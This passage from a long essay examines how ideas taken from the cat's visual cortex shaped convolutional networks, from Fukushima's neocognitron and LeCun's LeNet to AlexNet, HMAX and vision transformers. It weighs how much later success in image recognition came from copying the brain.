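The recordings were solid evidence of what the cells respond to, but Hubel and Wiesel had to infer how the cells are connected. Anatomy gave some support, because cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in narrow columns, so a complex cell would have the right simple cells nearby. They still called their schemes "obviously tentative". Later evidence has been mixed. *A theory of the brain* cites a study of the cat that found simple cells only in the layers that receive fibres from the thalamus, and complex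 cells at every depth. This fits the idea that simple cells come first. But other researchers found that some fibres from the thalamus connect directly to complex cells, which the scheme had not predicted.

### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a working model, mainly to understand the brain. He thought physiological experiments alone could hardly reveal how the brain recognises patterns, and that a model with the same ability would provide a strong clue. His earlier network, the cognitron, learned to recognise patterns but treated a pattern in a new position as a different one. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he solved this problem with alternating layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, and "C-cells", modelled on complex cells.

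Each S-cell looks for one feature in one small patch of the layer before it. It receives excitation through adjustable connections, and inhibition from a companion cell that measures the overall activity in the patch. In simplified form:

output = r × [(1 + e) / (1 + h) − 1], or zero if the result is negative

Here e is the total excitation, h is the inhibition, and r is a constant that sets how selective the cell is. If the feature fits the cell's connections, e might be 3 and h might be 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the cell fires. If the patch has just as much activity but in the wrong places, h is still 1 but e might fall to 1, and the cell stays silent. A higher r also increases h, so the cell fires only for a closer match. Fukushima had to compromise on selectivity, because a very selective cell misses distorted shapes and a less selective one confuses similar shapes.

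He arranged the S-cells in sheets he called cell-planes. All the cells in a plane have the same connection strengths, so they detect the same feature in different places. Each C-cell receives fixed connections from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane, and responds strongly if at least one of them does. If the feature moves a little, a different S-cell detects it and the C-cell keeps firing.

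The full network repeats this pair of layers three times. The last column describes roughly what the cells might respond to after the network has learned the letter A.

| Layer | Cells | What a cell responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 | Light at one point |
| First S-layer | 24 planes of 16 × 16 | A small feature, such as the peak of the A, in one place |
| First C-layer | 24 planes of 10 × 10 | The same feature anywhere in a small area |
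| Second S-layer | 24 planes of 8 × 8 | Several features in the right arrangement |
| Second C-layer | 24 planes of 6 × 6 | The same arrangement, with more freedom of position |
| Third S-layer | 24 planes of 2 × 2 | A larger arrangement, close to the whole letter |
| Third C-layer | 24 single cells | The whole letter, wherever it appears |

Hubel and Wiesel had not described the highest of these levels, so Fukushima had to extend their hierarchy by guesswork. Recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex gave him some encouragement, because some cells there responded to triangles, squares or the outline of a monkey's hand, almost regardless of position or size.

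The network learned without a teacher, meaning that nobody labelled the patterns it was shown. Whenever a pattern appeared, the S-cells that covered the same small area competed, and the one with the strongest response won. If a plane had several winners, only the strongest of them counted. The winning cell in a plane then strengthened its connections in proportion to the signals they had just carried, and the program made the same changes to every other cell in that plane. Because the planes competed, they came to specialise in different features. A person still had to check which pattern each output cell stood for.

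In the first test, Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, each 20 times and in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one output cell, a different one for each digit. The network recognised the digits regardless of their position, and also recognised examples that he had distorted, resized, damaged or covered with noise. In a second test, it learned to distinguish the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share several strokes.

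The neocognitron could learn all ten digits only if Fukushima adjusted its settings carefully and presented the patterns skilfully, and small changes to either could spoil the result. He suspected that 24 planes in each layer were too few, but his computer didn't have enough memory for more. His results show that the mechanism for tolerating shifts worked. They give little evidence of how well the network would have recognised real handwriting, because he reported examples of successes but did not measure an error rate on a large set of new images.

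Fukushima acknowledged that the hierarchy of Hubel and Wiesel "does not hold in its original form", but hoped that it still described the main flow of information. He also admitted that nobody knew whether real neurons keep their connections identical across a whole sheet of cells, or how they could. The best support he could find for this idea came from fish and amphibians. After researchers removed half of the animals' main visual centre in the midbrain, fibres from the retina regrew into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. This shows that fibres can find their proper places, but not that distant neurons learn exactly the same thing.

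### Filters, shared weights and pooling

Modern convolutional networks use a simpler version of Fukushima's cell-plane. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and calculate one output at each position. For a filter of 5 × 5 weights:

y(i, j) = f(b + Σ w(u, v) × x(i + u, j + v))

The sum runs over all 25 combinations of u and v from 0 to 4. The brightness of the image at each point is x, the filter's weights are w, b is the bias, and f is the nonlinear function. The grid of outputs is called a feature map, because it shows where in the image the filter found its feature. (In mathematics, convolution also flips the filter first, but this makes no practical difference when the network learns the weights.)

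A 2 × 2 filter with −1 in both left squares and +1 in both right squares behaves roughly like a simple cell. It detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. If every row of a 5 × 5 image is 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, there is such an edge between the second and third columns. Without a bias or nonlinear function, the filter outputs 2 where it straddles the edge and 0 everywhere else. If the image has a horizontal edge instead, the filter outputs 0 everywhere.

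The next step is pooling, which combines neighbouring outputs into one. In this example, pooling averages each 2 × 2 block of the feature map. All the rows are alike, so one row is enough to show what happens when the edge moves:

| Row of the image | Row of the feature map | Row after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 2 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 1 |

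If the edge moves one place to the left, it stays within the same block, so the feature map changes but the pooled result does not. If it moves one place to the right, it enters the next block, and the pooled result changes too. One pooling layer therefore tolerates only some small shifts, and a network needs several stages to tolerate larger ones.

Convolution also reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a 5 × 5 filter fits into it at 24 × 24 positions, which gives 576 outputs. Leaving biases aside, connecting every output to every input would require 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights. Connecting each output only to its own 5 × 5 patch would require 576 × 25 = 14,400, and sharing one filter across all the outputs would reduce that to 25.

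Small receptive fields reduce the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and sharing them reduces it by a further factor of 576. Sharing mainly helps the network learn. When the network learns to detect an edge in one corner of the image, it can immediately detect the same edge everywhere else, so it needs fewer examples. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of calculations, because the computer still has to apply the filter at every position.

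### Reading zip codes

Yann LeCun (then spelled Le Cun) and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined this structure with backpropagation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), they trained a network to read digits from zip codes on envelopes processed by the post office in Buffalo, New York. They also included printed digits in the data. The training set contained 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and the test set contained 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits.

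Each digit was a 16 × 16 image centered in a 28 × 28 grid. The first layer applied four filters to produce four 24 × 24 feature maps. A pooling layer averaged these down to 12 × 12. The next convolutional layer produced 12 maps of 8 × 8, and another pooling layer reduced them to 4 × 4. Ten output units, one for each digit, were connected to all 12 maps. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights and biases.

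After 30 passes through the training set, which took about three days on a workstation of the time, the network misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6 per cent. To bring that rate down to 1 per cent, the researchers had to reject the 9 per cent of handwritten digits that the network classified with the least confidence. This result is slightly optimistic, because they chose the rejection thresholds using the test set.

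The network also relied on a good deal of preparation. Contractors for the postal service had already found the zip codes and separated the digits, and another program had removed stray marks and resized the digits. About half of the network's errors came from digits the contractors had separated badly.

Le Cun and colleagues noted that their design resembled the neocognitron and differed mainly in its training method. They considered backpropagation more suitable for sorting images into known classes, but did not test this by training the same network with Fukushima's method. They also had thousands of real examples and far more computing power than Fukushima, so comparing the two projects can't show how much of the improvement came from backpropagation.

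### LeNet-5

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a larger network, LeNet-5, with six feature maps in its first layer, 16 in its second convolutional layer and about 60,000 adjustable weights. They trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits and tested it on another 10,000, all from MNIST, a collection they had put together. Half of the test digits came from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and none of these people had written any of the training digits.

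LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of the test digits. The researchers then added 540,000 randomly shifted, stretched or slanted copies of the training digits, and the error rate fell to 0.8 per cent. Some of the digits it still misread would also be ambiguous to people, but people could easily read several of the others. Banks in the United States were soon using a commercial system built around LeNet-5 to read millions of cheques, although convolutional networks did not take over image recognition in general until after 2012.

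The same researchers tested many other methods on these digits, and the results give some idea of how much the structure helped. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 300 units had about 238,000 weights and misread 4.7 per cent of the digits. LeNet-1, a small convolutional network with only about 2,600 weights, misread 1.7 per cent. The best fully connected network with two hidden layers misread 2.45 per cent, even with distorted examples to learn from.

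This is good evidence that the convolutional structure as a whole was useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the features that came from the brain. The convolutional networks had small receptive fields, shared weights and pooling, and the fully connected networks had none of these, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

Some methods with no connection to the brain did almost as well. One compared each new digit with stored examples, using a measure of distance that ignored small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness, and misread 1.1 per cent. Support vector machines, which look for the widest possible gap between classes of examples, misread between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent, depending on the version. These methods needed much more computation to read each digit. Even so, their success suggests that the important thing was to build in the knowledge that a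 digit stays the same when it moves or bends a little. Copying the visual cortex was one way to do that, but there were others.

### What was borrowed and what was added

LeCun has been open about the debt to Hubel and Wiesel. In lecture slides, LeCun labels the convolutional layers "simple cells" and the pooling layers "complex cells". The main features have different origins, however:

| Feature | In the cortex | In the neocognitron | In LeNet-5 |
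|---|---|---|---|
| Local receptive fields | Recorded directly | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchy | Inferred from recordings | Yes, extended by guesswork | Yes |
| Pooling | Proposed to explain complex cells | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly equal weights across the image | No known mechanism | Yes, as an assumption | Yes |
| Learning rule | Unknown | Competition between cells | Backpropagation |
| Labelled examples | Not needed for every image | None | 60,000 |

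Local receptive fields, hierarchy and pooling came from the cortex, although LeCun and colleagues also trace local receptive fields back to Rosenblatt's perceptron. It is harder to say whether shared weights came from the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel found that the cortex analyses each small region of the visual field repeatedly, with each column of cells handling a different orientation. A network with shared filters does something similar. But each neuron in the cortex has its own synapses, and no experiment had shown that these stay identical across cells in different places. Keeping the weights identical was an engineering idea, as were backpropagation and the use of a correct label for every image.

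The engineers also ignored much of what Hubel and Wiesel had found. In the 1962 study, 84 per cent of the cells responded to input from both eyes, and many responded best to movement. LeNet-5 processes one still image at a time. It also has no equivalent of the many connections that carry signals from later areas of the cortex back to earlier ones.

### What the builders understood

In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues passed Yudkowsky's test of defending a machine without mentioning the brain. The word appears in their paper only in "Optimal Brain Damage", the name of a method for removing unneeded weights. They defended the design by arguing that shapes consist of local features, that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others, and that a feature's exact position matters less than its position relative to other features. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten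 Zip Code Recognition* (1989), a related paper about the same problem, also recommends building knowledge of the task into the network's structure.

By 1998 they could also give a mathematical reason for using fewer weights. A network usually makes more errors on new examples than on the examples it learned from, and theory and experiments suggested that the gap follows an approximate rule:

gap = k × (h / P)^α

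P is the number of training examples, h measures the complexity of the functions the network can learn, k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. Sharing weights reduces h. If α is 0.5, reducing h to a quarter of its value halves the gap, as would having four times as many examples.

They wrote that it was "somewhat of a mystery" why fully connected networks with so many weights did as well as they did, since the rule suggested they should do worse. They also didn't know why training so rarely got stuck in a poor solution. Both gaps concerned the mathematics of training, which had not come from the brain, and they understood the features that had been borrowed from it much better.

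Fukushima therefore copied the visual cortex with some understanding of how it worked. Hubel and Wiesel had explained in 1962 how pooling could help an animal recognise a shape in different positions, 18 years before Fukushima used it for that purpose. He came closest to copying blindly when he repeated the same pair of layers beyond the levels that physiologists had described, but even there he knew what each pair was supposed to do and could test whether it did.

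Engineers might well have taken much longer to find this design if nobody had recorded from cats, as a supporter of imitation could argue. But the recordings provided a theory simple enough to write as a few equations, about a problem that engineers already wanted to solve. The resulting skill was also narrow. Similar networks had learned to recognise faces and speech sounds by 1998, but researchers had to train a new one for each task. Nobody has yet found an equally simple account of how the cortex plans or reasons, so anyone who wants to copy those abilities has much less to start from than Fukushima did.

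## How much of the later success in image recognition came from copying the brain

Convolutional networks became the dominant method in image recognition in 2012, 32 years after Fukushima described the neocognitron. A supporter of copying the brain could claim that the ideas borrowed from the visual cortex were sufficient for this success, were necessary for it, or only made it come sooner. People often treat these claims as one, but the same evidence can support one and count against another.

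### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. They gathered pictures from the web and paid people online to check what each one showed. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, researchers trained programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. A program could make five guesses per picture, because a photograph often contains several objects but had only one label. Its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

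Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) attributes this lead to the network's built-in assumptions that images have local structure, repeated features and a hierarchy of parts.

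The size of the lead is a poor measure of how much those assumptions contributed. The 15.3 per cent error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. Five networks trained only on the contest's pictures had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, and a single network had one of about 18 per cent.

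The runner-up had also borrowed from the visual cortex. It relied partly on SIFT, a hand-designed method that records which way the edges run in each small patch of an image and tolerates small shifts in their position. David Lowe, who invented SIFT, cited a model of complex cells in the visual cortex as a source for this part of the method. Both entries therefore detected local edges and tolerated some change in their position. The main difference was that AlexNet learned several layers of features from the images, while people had designed the features the runner-up used.

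### What had changed since LeNet-5

AlexNet had the same basic plan as LeNet-5, the digit reader of 1998, but almost everything around that plan had grown.

| | LeNet-5 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Size of each image | 28 × 28, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weights | About 60,000 | About 60 million |
| Hardware | One ordinary processor | Two graphics cards |

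There were 20 times as many images, and each contained 192 times as many numbers, so the training set was almost 4,000 times larger. Graphics processors made it possible to use that much data. Engineers had designed these chips for video games, which require applying the same simple operation to many numbers at once, and neural networks involve much the same kind of calculation. Training still took five to six days. The network didn't fit in one card's memory, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues split it across two.

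They also trained it differently. They cut each picture from a larger one at a random position and sometimes flipped it left to right, which gave 2,048 possible versions of every picture (32 × 32 positions, each flipped or not). In two of the last three layers they switched off a random half of the units at each training step, so that no unit could depend too heavily on particular others. This method, called dropout, made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

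AlexNet also used a different nonlinear function from LeNet-5. LeNet-5 used an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends, and backpropagation changes the weights very slowly where the slope is close to zero. AlexNet's units output zero if their total is negative and the total itself otherwise. In a test on smaller pictures, a network with this function reached the same training error about six times faster than one with an S-shaped curve. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) lists the function among the parts of current AI that neurons inspired. Fukushima's S-cells had already output zero whenever their result was negative, so in this case the older, more brain-like design was better.

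Krizhevsky and his colleagues also borrowed from biology a step in which strongly active units dampen their neighbours, as some real neurons do. It reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that it gave no benefit in their deeper networks, and left it out.

### Were the borrowed ideas sufficient?

The neocognitron already had local receptive fields, a hierarchy of layers and pooling in 1980. If these had been enough, the breakthrough would not have taken another three decades. A supporter of copying the brain can reply that the design was right and only lacked faster computers. Krizhevsky and his colleagues made a similar point about AlexNet, which they expected to improve simply with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets.

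But in that case the borrowed ideas were at most part of the reason for the later success. Fukushima's network was trained without labels and had no way to send an error back through its layers. In AlexNet, the part that resembles the cortex is the five convolutional layers, which contain about 2.3 million weights, or 4 per cent of the total. The rest are in three fully connected layers at the end, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before.

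The convolutional layers mattered even though they held only a small share of the weights. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points. This ablation shows that depth helped, but not whether a different kind of deep network would have done as well.

Later gains depended on depth too. In 2015, Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft won the contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent, using residual networks, or ResNets, of up to 152 layers. They had noticed that a plain network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20, even on its own training examples, so memorising could not be the cause. Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

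output = x + F(x)

A residual block outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F is the function its layers learn. If the block has nothing useful to add, F can stay near zero and x passes through almost unchanged. The slope of the output with respect to x is 1 plus the slope of F, so the error signal also has a direct path back to earlier layers. This solution came from studying a problem in training and didn't require any new facts about the cortex.

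### HMAX

The HMAX model kept closer to the biology. Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1999 to explain how the visual cortex recognises objects. Like the neocognitron, it alternates layers of simple and complex cells. The filters in its first layer are edge detectors, set by hand and modelled on recordings from the cortex.

The name comes partly from the "max" operation in its complex cells, whose output equals their strongest input. Suppose three simple cells detect the same kind of edge in different places. If one matches well and the others hardly at all, their outputs might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If all three match poorly, their outputs might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A cell that added its inputs would respond slightly more to the three poor matches (1.2) than to the one good match (1.1). The complex cell outputs 0.9 for the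 good match and 0.4 for the poor ones, so it responds more strongly to a clear edge in any of the three places.

HMAX was a strong model for its time. In 2007, Thomas Serre, Aude Oliva and Poggio tested whether an extended version could tell if a photograph contained an animal. The model was right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for people who saw each photograph for only a fraction of a second.

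It does far worse on a harder test. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, compared it with a 50-layer ResNet that had learned from about 64 million unlabelled video frames, recorded by cameras worn on people's heads. The ResNet learned to give similar outputs for frames close together in time and different outputs for the rest.

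The researchers then froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, a method called a linear probe. On 100 ImageNet categories, where random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time, the ResNet scored 70.3 per cent and HMAX scored 13.7 per cent.

The comparison can't show that resembling the cortex contributes little, because the ResNet was also much deeper and learned its features from months' worth of video. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe HMAX as "non-learnable", so its features stayed as its designers had set them. To measure what the resemblance contributes, someone would have to train an HMAX-like network on the same frames by the same method, or probe the ResNet with its weights still at their random starting values.

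An older experiment came closer to separating structure from learning. In 2009, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University, including LeCun, built a two-stage convolutional network with random filters and trained only the classifier on top. Given 30 training pictures of each of 101 kinds of object, it was right almost 63 per cent of the time, within about three points of their best trained version. Structure alone can therefore give surprisingly high accuracy when examples are few. Learning helps more as the number of examples grows, but the 2009 experiment used too few pictures to show this.

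### How a vision transformer works

If the features that engineers took from the cortex were necessary for image recognition, a network without them should fail. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested something close to this with the vision transformer, which they built by changing a language model's design as little as they could.

The network first cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a table of learned weights to produce a vector, a new list of numbers that represents the patch. It then adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid. Without this second vector, shuffling the patches would not change the result.

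Next comes attention, the step in which patches exchange information. From each patch's vector, the network calculates three more: a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, it compares that patch's query with the keys of all 196 patches, including its own. It compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, so the result is large when the vectors point the same way. These scores determine how much of each patch's value goes into the update. For all the patches together:

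Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Here is one update with only three patches, keys of length 4 (so √d is 2), and single numbers in place of the value vectors:

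| Patch | Query × key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 30 |

The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30 = 14.2. Patch A gets the largest weight because its key fits the query best. These weights depend on the contents of the picture, whereas in a convolutional network a neighbour's weight depends on its position and is the same for every picture.

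A transformer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, passes each patch through a small ordinary network, and repeats both steps over many layers. An extra vector, separate from the patches, collects information from them at each layer, and a classifier uses the final vector to predict the label.

Attention can carry information between any two patches in one layer, however far apart they are. A 3 × 3 filter carries information only one place further per layer, so it would need 13 layers to cross the grid of patches from edge to edge. But attention has to compare each of the 196 patches with all 196, so each round of comparison produces 196 × 196 = 38,416 scores. Doubling the width and height of the picture produces four times as many patches and 16 times as many scores.

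The design keeps some of the older structure. Cutting the picture into patches is a local operation, and the network applies the same weights to every patch, so this step is a convolution with a 16 × 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. The design drops the gradual growth of receptive fields from layer to layer and the pooling between layers. At the start of training, nothing in the network specifies which patches are neighbours.

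The trained network nevertheless learned some of this. Dosovitskiy and his colleagues found that neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and that some of the comparisons in the early layers gave most of their weight to nearby patches. Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues in Lausanne had already proved that an attention layer with suitable position information can reproduce any convolution if it has one comparison for each position in the filter (nine for a 3 × 3 filter). A transformer can therefore learn local structure if that helps it fit the data, but its design doesn't require it to.

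### Small and large datasets

When Dosovitskiy and his colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. The researchers then tried training first on a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures and afterwards on ImageNet. Their largest transformer now identified 88.6 per cent of pictures correctly with a single guess. The best comparable ResNet scored 87.5 per cent and needed about four times as much computation to train.

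Seol reads these results as support for built-in structure, since the network with fewer assumptions needed far more data to catch up. LeCun and colleagues' 1998 rule of thumb, that a simpler structure can substitute for extra examples, leads to the same expectation. If the rule's exponent α is 0.5, using 230 times the data shrinks the gap between training and test error by a factor of about 15, which leaves much less for structure to improve.

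But part of the transformer's early handicap came from how it was trained. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a transformer of the same design on ImageNet alone, using stronger distortions of the pictures and better training settings. It reached 83.1 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for Dosovitskiy's. They improved the result further by having a convolutional network teach the transformer, which they thought might pass on some of the teacher's inductive bias.

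Convolutional networks also improved when researchers applied newer methods to them. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of an ordinary 50-layer ResNet from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent by changing only how they trained it. They then changed its design step by step, borrowing several choices from transformers, to make ConvNeXt. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a convolutional network on about four billion pictures. It reached 90.4 per cent, about the same as transformers with similar amounts of computation.

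| Network | Type | Pictures used in training | Right with one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy, 2020 | Transformer | 1.3 million | 77.9% |
| Touvron, 2020 | Transformer | 1.3 million | 83.1% |
| Dosovitskiy, 2020 | Transformer | 300 million | 88.6% |
| Largest ConvNeXt, 2022 | Convolutional | 14 million | 87.8% |
| Smith, 2023 | Convolutional | 4 billion | 90.4% |

These networks differ in size and computation as well as in type, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of the two designs. It does show that high accuracy doesn't require a convolutional network. In 2021, other researchers at Google built a network without convolution or attention. It used only small ordinary networks to mix information within and between patches, and it reached about 88 per cent after training on the 300 million pictures.

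Transformers have since become the usual choice for the largest image models. In 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled pictures. Meta also trained small ConvNeXt networks to reproduce DINOv3's outputs, for use on devices with little computing power. In July 2026 Seol, who regrets this, described the transformer as still the field's default for pictures as well as text.

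Convolutional networks and transformers can perform similarly when trained on the same data. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet, which is convolutional, and a medium-sized vision transformer on the same head-camera video. In a linear probe with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the ResNet scored 49.6 per cent and the transformer 49.9. The transformer did much better at fine distinctions, such as species of flower or models of car, averaging 51.6 per cent against the ResNet's 38.4. But it has more than three times as many weights, and the researchers tuned each network's training separately.

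A study of newborn chicks also casts doubt on the idea that transformers always need huge amounts of data. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood simulated what chicks had seen in an experiment where they saw almost nothing but a single object. A vision transformer trained on this material learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. The training relied on the order of the frames, which the usual ImageNet methods ignore, so that order may have provided some of the structure missing from the network's wiring.

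### Did attention come from neuroscience?

If attention had come from the brain, the rise of transformers would have replaced one borrowed idea with another. In a survey of neuroscience and general AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that theories of attention and neural synchrony directly inspired the attention mechanism, though they cite no evidence for the link. Demis Hassabis and three colleagues make a better-known argument for the same side in a 2017 review. They point out that the primate visual system examines a scene piece by piece, and that this led engineers to build networks that took a series of "glimpses" of a picture.

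Biology did influence those networks, but the attention used in transformers descends from work on translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio set out to improve translation networks, which had to compress an entire sentence into a fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Their network could instead weigh all the words of the original each time it produced a word of the translation. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer around a similar step in 2017. They justified it mainly by its speed and results, and neither group's paper based its argument on neuroscience.

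Bahdanau later described how he got the idea, in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public in 2024. He had thought of learning English at school, and of how his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts as he translated. According to Bahdanau, Bengio suggested the word "attention" when the paper was nearly finished. So Bahdanau modeled the idea on something people can notice themselves doing, rather than on a circuit in the brain.

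Fellous and colleagues are more careful than Shankar and colleagues. They say that complex cells inspired pooling, but describe attention only as "akin to" the way local circuits in the cortex adjust their response to a stimulus according to its surroundings. This similarity doesn't show where the idea of attention came from. They also list ways transformers differ from the brain, such as breaking their input into separate tokens, relying on dense matrix calculations and mostly lacking feedback.

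The calculation would also be awkward for a circuit made only of neurons, Shankar and colleagues note, because it compares every query with every key and then divides by a total over all of them. They describe proposals in which astrocytes, a type of glial cell, supply the total, or in which brief changes in individual synapses do the matching. Researchers made these proposals after engineers had built the transformer, to find something in the brain that works the same way. Even if one is correct, it did not guide the transformer's design.

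The same pattern seems to hold more widely between neuroscience and AI. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) presents a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra. He finds that the connection is real and strengthening, but narrow. Most of what neuroscientists take from AI is tools, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. In his view, recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery".

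Citations are an imperfect record of influence. Le Cun and colleagues hardly mentioned the brain in 1989, though their network closely resembled a model of the visual cortex. Researchers can also cite Hubel and Wiesel out of courtesy without using their work. Still, convolutional networks fit Duarte's description well, because the idea they took from neuroscience was already 50 years old when AlexNet won.

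### Built-in structure and the bitter lesson

Seol draws on this history to argue that the cortex uses different structures for different problems, while AI now uses one structure for everything and makes up for the poor fit with more data. He calls convolutional networks the last architecture that "got structure right". He would like AI systems to combine several different modules, including a convolutional one for vision.

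Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know about the problem, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a breakthrough comes from a more general method that uses more computing power for search or learning. He advised researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

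AlexNet seems to fit Sutton's account, because learned features beat hand-designed ones once there was enough computing power. It also fits Seol's, because the winning network had the stronger assumptions about images. Sutton acknowledged such assumptions when he wrote that modern vision networks had discarded edges and other hand-made features, and kept only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. The vision transformer, which appeared a year after his essay, removed most of these remaining assumptions.

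They disagree less about the facts than about which resource will be scarce. If data and computing power keep growing, an assumption that cuts the data needed by a factor of ten soon loses its value, and it may hold the network back if it is slightly wrong. Where data are limited, as in some medical imaging or in a robot that must learn from its own experience, the same assumption could decide whether the system works. Seol's argument is stronger about efficiency than about what is possible, since transformers can recognise images.

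He also thinks transformers succeeded partly by luck. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines, and transformers consist largely of the matrix multiplications that graphics processors do best. Their popularity is therefore not proof of merit, but convolutional networks had the same advantage in 2012, on the same kind of chip. Designs with irregular or sparse activity, which are in some ways closer to the brain than transformers or convolutional networks, did badly on this hardware.

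Sutton's advice does not rule out copying the brain. He objected to building in the contents of minds, which he thought hopelessly complex, but a general learning method taken from the brain would satisfy him. Engineers took something between the two from the cat's visual cortex, an assumption about images that was simple enough to help for decades. They could partly do without it once they had hundreds of millions of pictures.

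### Did copying make success come sooner?

The evidence for this weaker claim is much stronger. Convolutional networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, when computers were slow and labelled examples were scarce. In 2012, AlexNet, also a convolutional network, needed only two gaming graphics cards and the ImageNet dataset. The hardware used for Dosovitskiy's largest transformer could perform several thousand times as many operations over its training run as AlexNet's could, though the transformer was also far more accurate.

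Other evidence suggests that the head start may have been short. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a fully connected network, without small receptive fields, shared weights or pooling, on the same digits as LeNet-5. With graphics processors, many hidden layers and a constant supply of distorted examples, it misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, less than half of LeNet-5's 0.8 per cent.

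On photographs, Touvron's smallest transformer, trained on ImageNet alone, was right on its first guess 72 per cent of the time, while a single AlexNet was right about 59 per cent of the time. The transformer needs roughly 1.3 billion multiplications per picture and went through the training set 300 times, compared with about 0.7 billion and 90 times for AlexNet. Its training therefore took about six times as much computation, which a well-equipped laboratory could have managed in 2012 or soon after.

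But nobody knew how to train such a network in 2012. The distortions and settings that Touvron's group used came largely from years of work on convolutional networks, much of it done because AlexNet led researchers to take neural networks seriously. Without a design that worked early, researchers might have spent those years on something else, and we can only guess how long the delay would have been.

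Copying the brain also had a limited effect on when image recognition succeeded. The borrowed ideas were ready by 1980, but for most of the following decades engineers lacked the data and fast chips to make full use of them. Kokotajlo found much the same with aeroplanes, where engine power determined which decade they arrived in. If the experiments on cats had happened 15 years later, banks might have had to wait longer for cheque readers, but engineers would probably still have had the ideas in time for ImageNet.

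## Whether recognition networks came to resemble the visual cortex

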